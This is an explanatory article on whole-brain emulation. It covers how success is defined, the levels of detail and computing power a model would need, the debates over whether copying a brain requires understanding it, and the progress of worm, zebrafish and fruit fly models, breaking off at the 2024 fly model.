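# Whole-brain emulation and the problem of matching a simulated brain to one person

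## What is whole-brain emulation, and what would count as success?

Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is the proposal to copy a brain's structure and causal workings into a computer model that then runs as the brain did. In science fiction and popular writing, it is usually called "uploading". Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys progress since the Roadmap and keeps its central definitions.

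Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The term "whole-brain emulation" covers two goals. One is to simulate a working human brain that isn't a copy of any particular person's. The other is to copy a specific person, including their memories, skills and habits.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing electrical signals. A typical neuron has branches that receive signals and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse called a spike down the axon. Each spike lasts about a millisecond. Spikes from one neuron are all roughly the same size, so the neuron conveys information through their timing and frequency. Some animals mostly do without spikes. In *C. elegans*,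 a widely studied worm about a millimetre long, most neurons seem to use signals that vary smoothly in strength.

The axon of one neuron meets the next neuron at a synapse. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (at an excitatory synapse) or less likely (at an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and a single neuron can have synapses with thousands of others. Hormones and slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators also change how neurons respond, as do the brain's non-neuronal cells, the glia. Researchers have not settled which of these an emulation must include.

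Synapses change with use. They strengthen or weaken, new ones form, and old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most think it is how the brain learns and stores memories. If they are right, much of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's is the pattern and strength of its synapses.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. (Some researchers also use the word for coarser maps of the links between brain regions.) Like a wiring diagram without the component values, it shows that two neurons connect but gives much less information about how strongly one affects the other or how readily either fires. A modeller must supply those values as parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model's equations. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds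 of parameters, and detailed versions often have millions.

### The steps of an emulation project

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building and running the model.

Recording has to happen while the animal is alive. Researchers insert electrodes that pick up spikes, or they engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active and watch the glow through a microscope. They can also use optogenetics to switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see what changes elsewhere, which lets them identify causes rather than just the correlations found by passive recording. Hospital scanners, which measure blood flow or electrical activity at the scalp, cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons.

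Mapping takes place after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

In the last step, modellers write equations for each neuron, connect the digital neurons according to the connectome, and adjust the parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can then test the model against recordings they did not use to fit it. They can also connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare the body's behaviour with the animal's.

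The recordings therefore help to set the parameters and also supply the standard for judging the result. Sandberg and Bostrom instead divided the work into three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. They had no separate stage for recording from the living brain. They expected the interpretation stage to estimate the parameters from the scan, and said that inferring function from structure needed a research push. Zanichelli and colleagues still list that problem as unsolved. They add that data sets combining brain structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, which matters a good deal if the aim is to copy an individual.

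### Simulation and emulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old computer is a program that reproduces what the machine's processor and memory did, so the old software runs on it unchanged. It does not reproduce the currents in the circuits, because the software depended only on the bits those currents represented.

Sandberg and Bostrom carry this over to brains. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, whereas an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description. They also give a stricter version. Let *x(t)* be the state of a brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O(t)* its output. The brain then follows two rules:

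*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

The rule *f* takes the brain from one state to the next, and *g* turns the state into behaviour. A model has its own states *X(t)* and rules *F* and *G*. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A simulation can produce the right outputs with the wrong *F* if *G* compensates for the error.

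Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two runs have little in common. A real brain very probably contains such chaos, and no model could follow it moment by moment for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise, so that the brain itself might have produced the model's run. Any test of success by this standard has to let the emulated person say anything the original could have said on a given morning, even if the original would have said something else.

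Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely generate a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation because its inner workings are unrelated to those of the brain that produced the text.

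Their definition speaks of causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", which leaves the choice to the modeller. One model can be an emulation at the level of whole neurons and only a simulation at the level of the molecules inside them. To stop the word from stretching too far they propose a floor, the "minimal brain emulation". The website of the project, where Zanichelli and colleagues present *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements. The model must:

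- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- take its wiring from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each cell as at least a "point neuron", a unit that fires but has no shape;
- run on the timescale of neuronal spikes.

The definition of "whole brain" changed between versions of the report. The October 2025 preprint counts a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. The final report, dated January 2026 on Schons's project page, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, raises the threshold to 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Both thresholds are conventions, and neither guarantees that a person could spare the missing neurons. In a human brain, 10 percent of neurons is 8.6 billion and 5 percent is 4.3 billion.

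A model can meet the five minimum requirements without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as how closely the model's predictions match a biological reference. The requirements also leave out plasticity, so a model could meet them all even if its synapses never changed and it could not learn. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires more of what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, adding the growth and pruning of connections, neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. He notes that no official definition exists.

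### The Roadmap's ladder of success

Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine criteria of success on six levels.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list joined, so that each component in the brain has an entry |
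| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
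| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normal human job, and to win acceptance in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A model that really is a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are stores of data, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as emulations. Level 3 is the lowest level at which anything runs, and a model that did nothing but drift in and out of something like sleep might reach it. Level 4 requires learning, so a model that only just met the 2025 minimum could fall short of it.

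*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* includes the three criteria on level 6 for completeness but sets them aside because they are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. It also leaves open whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also satisfy any of the three. An emulation could in principle match a person on every measure at level 5 while philosophers still disagreed about whether it was conscious, or whether it was that person.

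Sandberg and Bostrom define a "person emulation" in their text as a mind emulation of one particular mind, but in their table they also use the phrase as another name for 6a. This is confusing because an emulation can meet 6a by holding down a job, which does not require being anyone in particular. Only the extreme case of 6a, a personalised Turing test, concerns a specific person. In that test, people who knew the original cannot tell whether the answers come from the original or from the emulation.

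### A working human brain or a particular person's

The goal, the evidence and the tests all change between level 4 and level 5.

An emulation of a generic brain succeeds if it behaves like a member of its species. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, in the magazine Asterisk, says a simulated worm should react as a real one would when poked or exposed to light, and should go on behaving like a real worm without accumulating errors over time. The human equivalent would be a model that sleeps and wakes, learns a list of words, recognises faces and solves puzzles, performing anywhere within the healthy human range.

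An emulation of a particular person should match that person, including their faults. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely a model's behaviour matches that of the original individual or of stereotyped brains. They propose measuring it with a large set of tests, ranging from the activity of single neurons to memory, language and motor skill. They point out that if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. A model that read fluently would be a less accurate copy, even though it would score higher on the reading test.

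The two goals also differ in the data they can use. Someone building a generic brain can pool measurements from many donors and fill the gaps with averages. The original connectome of *C. elegans*, published in 1986, was such a composite. A composite is a reasonable way to learn how a worm is wired, but it cannot capture what is peculiar to one worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms, and that this may contribute to differences in their behavior. Human brains have far more time and experience in which to diverge than worm brains do.

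The same mistake can also be harmless for one goal and serious for the other. Suppose the tracing software misses a small share of synapses, scattered through the brain. The resulting model might still think, talk and learn like a normal adult, which would satisfy level 4. But Linssen and Koene observe that if synapses hold memories, the missing ones could leave the person's memories incomplete or distorted, much as amnesia does.

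Sandberg and Bostrom's test for level 5 shows how hard it is to define a match. The emulation's activity should be "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". This could mean that the emulation is closer to the original than any other person's brain is, or that it is closer to the original than it is to any other person's brain. On both readings, how close the emulation must be depends on how much people differ. A rough likeness could pass if people differ greatly, and a good likeness could fail if the original has an identical twin with a similar life. Level 5 also requires the emulation to keep most of the person's memories and skills. This requirement does not depend on other people, and it is closer to what someone hoping to be copied would want. Neither requirement comes with a scale for measuring similarity.

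An attempt to copy a particular person needs such a scale before the copy exists. The modeller must choose from an enormous number of candidates, each a complete setting of the model's structure and parameters, and a great many of them would make plausible human brains. A fitness function is the rule that scores how well each candidate matches the target person. The term comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program generates candidates, keeps the ones that score well, varies them and scores them again. Linssen and Koene also treat choosing an emulation's parameters as an optimisation problem, and they warn that an overall measure of fidelity is difficult to define. A project to emulate a generic human brain can score its candidates against what is normal for humans. When the target is a particular person, the rule must also give a low score to a healthy, intelligent human brain that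 belongs to somebody else.

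## Why think a human brain could be emulated?

The case for emulation is that people could copy a brain's workings without knowing why it is built that way, as engineers can with a machine. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that an old program will run on an emulator even if nobody understands how it works. Hanson thinks the same approach will work for brains once there are cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell. He expects all of these within roughly a century.

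Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions behind whole-brain emulation. They amount to an argument with five premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical workings produce everything it does.
2. A computer can calculate those workings, or at least all of them that affect behaviour.
3. At some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering to the mind.
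4. Researchers can measure a brain at that level and model its parts accurately.
5. Engineers can build a computer that runs the model.

If all five are true, someone could emulate a human brain, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole produces thought.

Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that an emulation needs only the brain and some parts of the body. Including the spinal cord would add little work, since it has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. A generic cord might replace the person's own, though the emulated person could spend months paralysed while adapting to it. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, found this assumption odd because how much of the body to include is a choice about what to copy and has little bearing on whether copying is possible.

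### Is the brain physical and computable?

Few neuroscientists doubt that the brain is physical, and an emulation that only had to behave correctly would need no stronger philosophical assumption. A conscious emulation would also require multiple realisability, which means that the same mental state can occur in different materials. Koene sees some evidence for this in patients who recover a lost ability after brain damage because other tissue takes over.

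Critics often object that a simulated brain is no more a brain than simulated water is wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers by distinguishing a duplicate of a brain, which has the same physical make-up, from a realisation, which has the same organisation in its own physical dynamics, whatever its material. On this view, consciousness requires realisation, and merely describing a machine as running the right computation would not be enough. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, is more doubtful. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, he says that conscious experience does not seem reducible to simpler things in the way that digestion or disease is.

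One objection to the premise that a computer can calculate the brain's workings is that thought depends on quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum superpositions in neurons would collapse within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to influence nerve signals. Supporters of quantum theories of thought reply that some mechanism might protect the superpositions. If they were right, an emulation would need a quantum computer and a kind of scan that nobody has yet conceived.

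A digital number can approximate a continuous quantity as closely as anyone likes, because each extra bit halves the rounding error. This weakens another objection to emulation, that brains are analogue and computers are digital. A neuron's voltage varies over roughly 100 millivolts. Sixteen bits divide that range into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, well below the background noise in recordings from brain tissue, which is typically tens of microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the brain's own noise limits the precision an emulation needs. They think a random number generator could supply the noise.

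The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis argues that the brain is incomputable because consciousness arises from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells. Koene replies that Nicolelis offers no evidence for this, and that neurons have many ways of keeping their signals reliable, such as firing in bursts and in redundant groups. An unpredictable system can also be computable, since a computer can calculate a chaotic system step by step even though its forecast eventually goes wrong.

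### How much detail would an emulation need?

Whole-brain emulation assumes "scale separation", meaning that below some level, finer detail stops mattering. An emulator can ignore the currents in a computer's circuits for this reason, whereas predicting the large swirls in a turbulent fluid requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain lacked scale separation. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, which suggests that a model coarser than the single neuron would miss something.

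They divide the possible models into eleven levels of detail, which are separate from their levels of success. Each level from the spiking network down represents everything the level above it does, and more. The table gives the memory needed to hold a model of a human brain and the arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS) needed to run it in real time.

| Level | Name | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) |
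|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the style of classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of each neuron and state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
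| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the assembled proteins are | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
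| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

The spiking network has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. Each connection uses eight bytes, four for where it leads and four for its current state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. The electrophysiological model divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments with ten one-byte numbers each, so it needs only slightly more memory. It needs far more processing because each compartment takes about 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second. Sandberg and Bostrom call the figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". Their inputs for the spiking network multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOPS, ten times the total they report.

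In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to represent the states or locations of protein complexes. John Fiala, who introduced the original version of this scale of detail, thought a spiking network was the least detailed model that could capture what is specific to one person's brain. He expected that a full account of what ion channels and other molecules contribute would need the metabolome or something finer.

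Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question as central and unresolved. Jeffrey Brown, who builds brain-mapping AI tools at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on what would be good enough.

### Could a computer run the model?

The American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. That is enough processing power for a spiking network, by the figures Sandberg and Bostrom list, but only about two-thirds of the memory. An electrophysiological model would need more than 5,000 times El Capitan's processing power. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips that the company xAI assembled for training AI, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second at low numerical precision, about a hundredth of what the electrophysiological model would need.

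Zanichelli and colleagues reach a more hopeful estimate by modelling simpler neurons. Their more detailed scenario gives each neuron five compartments, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply about 10,000. With five compartments per neuron, a human brain would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a fly's brain would fit on one modern graphics chip. These models leave out neuromodulators, glia and lasting changes to synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

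Moving data is now a bigger problem than arithmetic. Peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold in the same period. A typical simulation updates every synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds, which keeps those links busy. Programs that update a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

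Simulations have already come close to human size. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one that used 14,000 graphics chips, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator on the LineShine supercomputer at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, a tenth of the Roadmap's figure. But nobody has mapped a human connectome, so these models cannot copy any particular person's wiring.

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower because they cover only what a machine would need to match the brain's competence, which it could do without reproducing any particular brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, adopts Joe Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for matching that competence in a brain-like way.

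### Hanson's argument that brains are built to process signals

Hanson expects a fairly coarse model to be enough, and gives his reasons in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to the writer Tim Lee. Lee argued that programmers can emulate a computer only because its designers specified which details matter. Nobody wrote a specification for the brain, so a modeller has to guess. Lee thought small errors in the guesses would grow, as errors do in a long-range weather forecast.

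Hanson answers that brains, unlike the weather, have a function. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs, but it also has an enormous number of other properties that can vary, such as the exact positions of its molecules. If those variations affected the signals, the device would be unreliable. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate from everything else going on inside it, which Hanson calls decoupling. Natural selection has favoured brains that perform particular functions reliably, so brain cells should be decoupled too. A modeller would then need to know only which signals each type of cell receives and how it turns them into outputs.

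As evidence, Hanson points to the 200,000 people who had artificial ears when he was writing. The devices don't simulate the ear's physics in detail, but their users can hear. He also notes that people function fairly well after a knock on the head, or on drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters.

This is good evidence that a rough model could do useful things, but weaker evidence that it could preserve a particular person's memories. Hanson's aim is to replace human workers, and he says the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be plenty for that. An artificial ear also feeds into a living brain, which can learn to interpret an imperfect signal. But an emulation would consist entirely of approximations, and errors in one part could add to those in the next.

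Koene favours a similar method. A researcher chooses a piece of the brain, decides which signals entering and leaving it matter, and finds the mathematical rule that connects them. Engineers call this system identification, and Koene complains that the Roadmap did not explicitly address it. Choosing the signals is easy for a computer chip, where voltages matter and heat does not, but harder for the brain. Koene suspects that the timing of spikes will often be enough but that some parts of the brain will need deeper measurements.

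### Byrnes's case against copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might work, doubts that anyone will emulate a brain without understanding it first. He agrees that mapping a human connectome is the right place to start, but he worries that cells send and store signals in ways that a modeller would overlook without knowing what the cells are for.

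One of his examples is breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Explaining the pulses took decades, although the neurons were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. In the model that worked, published in 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals diffuse to nearby cells without passing through a synapse.

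Byrnes also describes how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours earlier. A new taste sets off two chemical processes in certain neurons of the cortex. Both processes start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste. One winds down about three hours later and the other about eight hours later, which probably allows the brain to connect the taste with the nausea. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find recordings from these neurons baffling.

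In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends output through its dendrites. Many neurons also have "metabotropic" receptors, which do more than open a channel for electric current. When a chemical binds to one, it can start a chain of reactions that changes how the cell learns or which genes it uses.

People who want to copy the brain without understanding it often assume that it has a few kinds of parts arranged in many different circuits. If so, modelling the parts is less work than explaining the circuits. Byrnes suspects there may be about as many kinds of odd parts as there are circuits to explain, in which case copying saves little work. He adds that someone who doesn't know what a part is supposed to do cannot tell whether an error in the model of that part matters.

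Byrnes's examples count less against emulation if researchers can learn how each type of part works once and reuse the answer. Researchers did eventually explain the oxytocin pulses with a model built from the properties of individual cells, and they don't need to rediscover that model for every mother. The model's values for a particular person would still have to come from that person's brain. Byrnes's point about errors is harder to answer, because a model of a whole brain has many parts that could be wrong, and a wrong model can sometimes still fit the data.

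### Davidad's proposal and the speed of thought

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed a project that he thinks might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discusses it with Sandberg and others in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). Part of the discussion is about which of the brain's molecules an emulation could ignore.

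Dalrymple starts with what he calls the standard argument. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time a chemical can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but cannot diffuse much further. Everything else in a fast reaction must therefore be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in brain tissue exist only across membranes. So the processing happens at membranes and synapses, and an emulation can leave out things like the chemical marks on DNA and the networks that regulate genes.

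Dalrymple thinks people often wrongly conclude that the shapes and connections of the neurons are all they need for an emulation. Proteins embedded in the membranes carry out much of the signaling. Some turn an incoming neurotransmitter into an electrical signal, and others start a spike, end it, or release the neurotransmitter at the far end of the axon. Dalrymple bets that at least dozens of these proteins differ enough to matter. People building an emulation would then need to know how densely each kind is packed in every part of every neuron's membrane. He is about 70 percent confident that this will be a blocker.

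Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about proteins. Dalrymple prefers expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that were too small before. They attach fluorescent tags to the proteins they want to study. Because a microscope can distinguish only a limited number of colours, dozens of proteins would need some kind of barcode. Technicians could apply one set of tags, wash it out and apply the next, but repeated washing might damage the tissue. Or chemists could join several colours into a single tag, though it would have to be small enough to fit on one protein. Dalrymple is not sure how plausible the chemistry is.

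He also works out the cost of the microscopes. The brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them elevenfold in each direction increases this to 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope that images 10,000 cubic micrometres a second would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, so finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

X-rays from a particle accelerator called a synchrotron could scan a human brain for about $3 billion, if engineers can make the imaging ten times faster than it is now. But X-rays can distinguish very few tags, so they would be enough only if the size and shape of a synapse revealed which proteins it contained. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung is more optimistic. He has proposed that the brain has only a few hundred types of cell and that a neuron's shape shows which type it is. Dalrymple doubts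 this, because he thinks memories depend largely on the density of receptors at individual synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from mice. A 2021 study by Holler and others found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one region of the cortex, though a model may need other properties as well.

A commenter on the dialogue objected to the argument from speed because most of the thinking that people care about takes minutes rather than seconds and may depend on changes at synapses. A model of only the fast electrical activity might react normally but be unable to work through a new problem. One question the discussion left open was whether the upload would resemble H.M., a famous patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

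### Glia, neuropeptides and gene expression

Slow processes in the brain help set the strengths and thresholds that govern fast activity, and they keep changing those values over hours or days. A sufficiently detailed scan might capture the values at one moment, but the emulation would still need rules for how they change. Without those rules, its mood, alertness and memories would stay fixed.

Glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and waves of calcium spread through networks of them. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation might have to include them. That would increase storage at least tenfold, but processing would increase much less because glial calcium signals take seconds or longer. Dalrymple estimates about a 30 percent chance that glia will be a blocker. He thinks their computations probably depend on their own membrane proteins, which a scan of the whole brain would include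 anyway.

Neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules that includes oxytocin, are harder to dismiss. They and other neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that modelling them is probably crucial. In 2008 biologists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, and the number of receptors with no known transmitter suggested that about 50 more transmitters were still to be found. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers now have sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, so they cannot yet observe most of these chemicals in a living brain.

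Gene expression, the process by which a cell uses its genes to make proteins, may also store information. A few neuroscientists think much of memory resides in the cell nucleus. Byrnes considers that view exaggerated but doubts that the effect is small enough to ignore. Including it would require emulating the brain at the proteome level, which takes 10²⁶ FLOPS. But that figure assumes the computer updates every protein 10,000 times a second. Updating them once a second would reduce it to 10²², the same as for electrophysiology. The greater difficulty is learning what the slow processes do and measuring their state in one person's brain.

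### The weakest premise

The argument needs a single level of detail that is fine enough to capture the mind and coarse enough to scan and run. A model of every molecule would very probably be fine enough, but nobody knows how to scan a brain that finely, and running the model would take 10⁴³ FLOPS. Computers can almost run a spiking network the size of a human brain, but such a network may leave out something essential. Defending one premise with the molecular model and another with the spiking network would be a mistake.

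The weakest premise is that researchers can measure a brain at the necessary level and turn the measurements into an accurate model. The hardware shortfall for an electrophysiological model is large, but its size is known, and better chips and simpler neuron models would both reduce it. By contrast, nobody has yet shown how to label dozens of proteins throughout a human brain, or how to infer from a dead brain everything a model of the living one would need. These tasks are harder when the model must match one particular person.

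Researchers can test the premise on a small scale first. Dalrymple suggests organoids, tiny clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. A team could record all of an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. However, an organoid has no behaviour to compare and no memories anyone could ask about. A worm does have behaviour, and Dalrymple would make finishing the emulation of *C. elegans* one of the first uses of a billion dollars.

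## How far has emulation of real nervous systems got?

Researchers have mapped every neuron in a worm and in a fruit fly, and models of both animals can reproduce a few of their behaviours. No model yet does everything either animal does. For mice and humans, the maps and recordings cover only small parts of the brain. The table shows the approximate state of the data, mainly from figures compiled by Schons and by Zanichelli and colleagues.

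| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 150 |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million |
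| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001 percent of the brain | Small patches in hospital patients |

Most models of these animals mix data from several individuals. A team might take the wiring from one animal and the electrical properties of the neurons from others, then test the model against a third group. Such a model can be accurate for the species even though nobody has compared it with the animal that supplied the wiring.

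### Why the worm still lacks an emulation

White and colleagues spent about 15 years on the 1986 connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms.

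OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate a working animal from this wiring. It joins a model of the neurons to a simulated body. The developers lacked measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current through a neuron's membrane, so they used values from similar channels in other species. Their virtual worm can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or follow a chemical trail. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm cannot react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, combines sensing with movement and reproduces a real worm's zigzag path.

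OpenWorm's developers check the simulated worm's movements against tracking data from real worms, and its neural activity against recordings. These checks compare the model with worms in general. The 1986 wiring map combines data from several worms, so the model has no individual worm to match.

The worm is hard to record despite its small size. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second as it crawls, and its body bends into loops that tracking software loses track of. In one of the largest data sets, from 2023, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, taking 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes per worm. Schons puts the best coverage of freely moving worms lower, at under a third of their neurons. Electrodes record faster, but researchers have to immobilise the worm and cut it open to use them, and can then measure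 only one or a few cells.

Better maps of the worm's wiring would not solve the whole problem, because its neurons often send signals outside that wiring. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others in the head, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the connectome predicted. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, which bypass the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 of them, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

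Nobody has yet shown brain emulation working from start to finish, even on the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Critics often cite the worm as evidence that a connectome is not enough, but a lack of data explains much of the delay. White and colleagues published the wiring decades before anyone could record or stimulate many of the neurons, and researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people in the world working directly on brain emulation, according to an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

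Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to predict worms' neural activity without using their wiring. They trained artificial neural networks on the first half of recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. This test compares a model with the animals that supplied its data, but the networks are simulations, not emulations.

### Larval zebrafish: wiring and activity from the same animal

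Larval zebrafish are nearly transparent, so a microscope can film most of the brain at once. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks. They then scanned the same larva's brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, this took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Software has traced the neurons, and the researchers expected to finish correcting the traces in 2026.

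ZAPBench, released in March 2025, is a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict one fish's future neural activity from its past activity. Once the fish's connectome is finished, modellers could also test whether its wiring improves the predictions, and whether another fish's wiring would do just as well. This would directly test how much an individual's connectome contributes. It would still miss much of the fast activity, because recordings of this kind usually take between 1 and 30 images a second and neurons can fire much faster.

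Existing zebrafish models cover less. One uses part of the connectome to predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes in position. Another has a virtual body and reproduces the fish's habit of swimming along with a moving background.

### The 2024 fruit fly model

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete adult connectome. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of one female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a running model of 127,400 neurons built from a version of this map.

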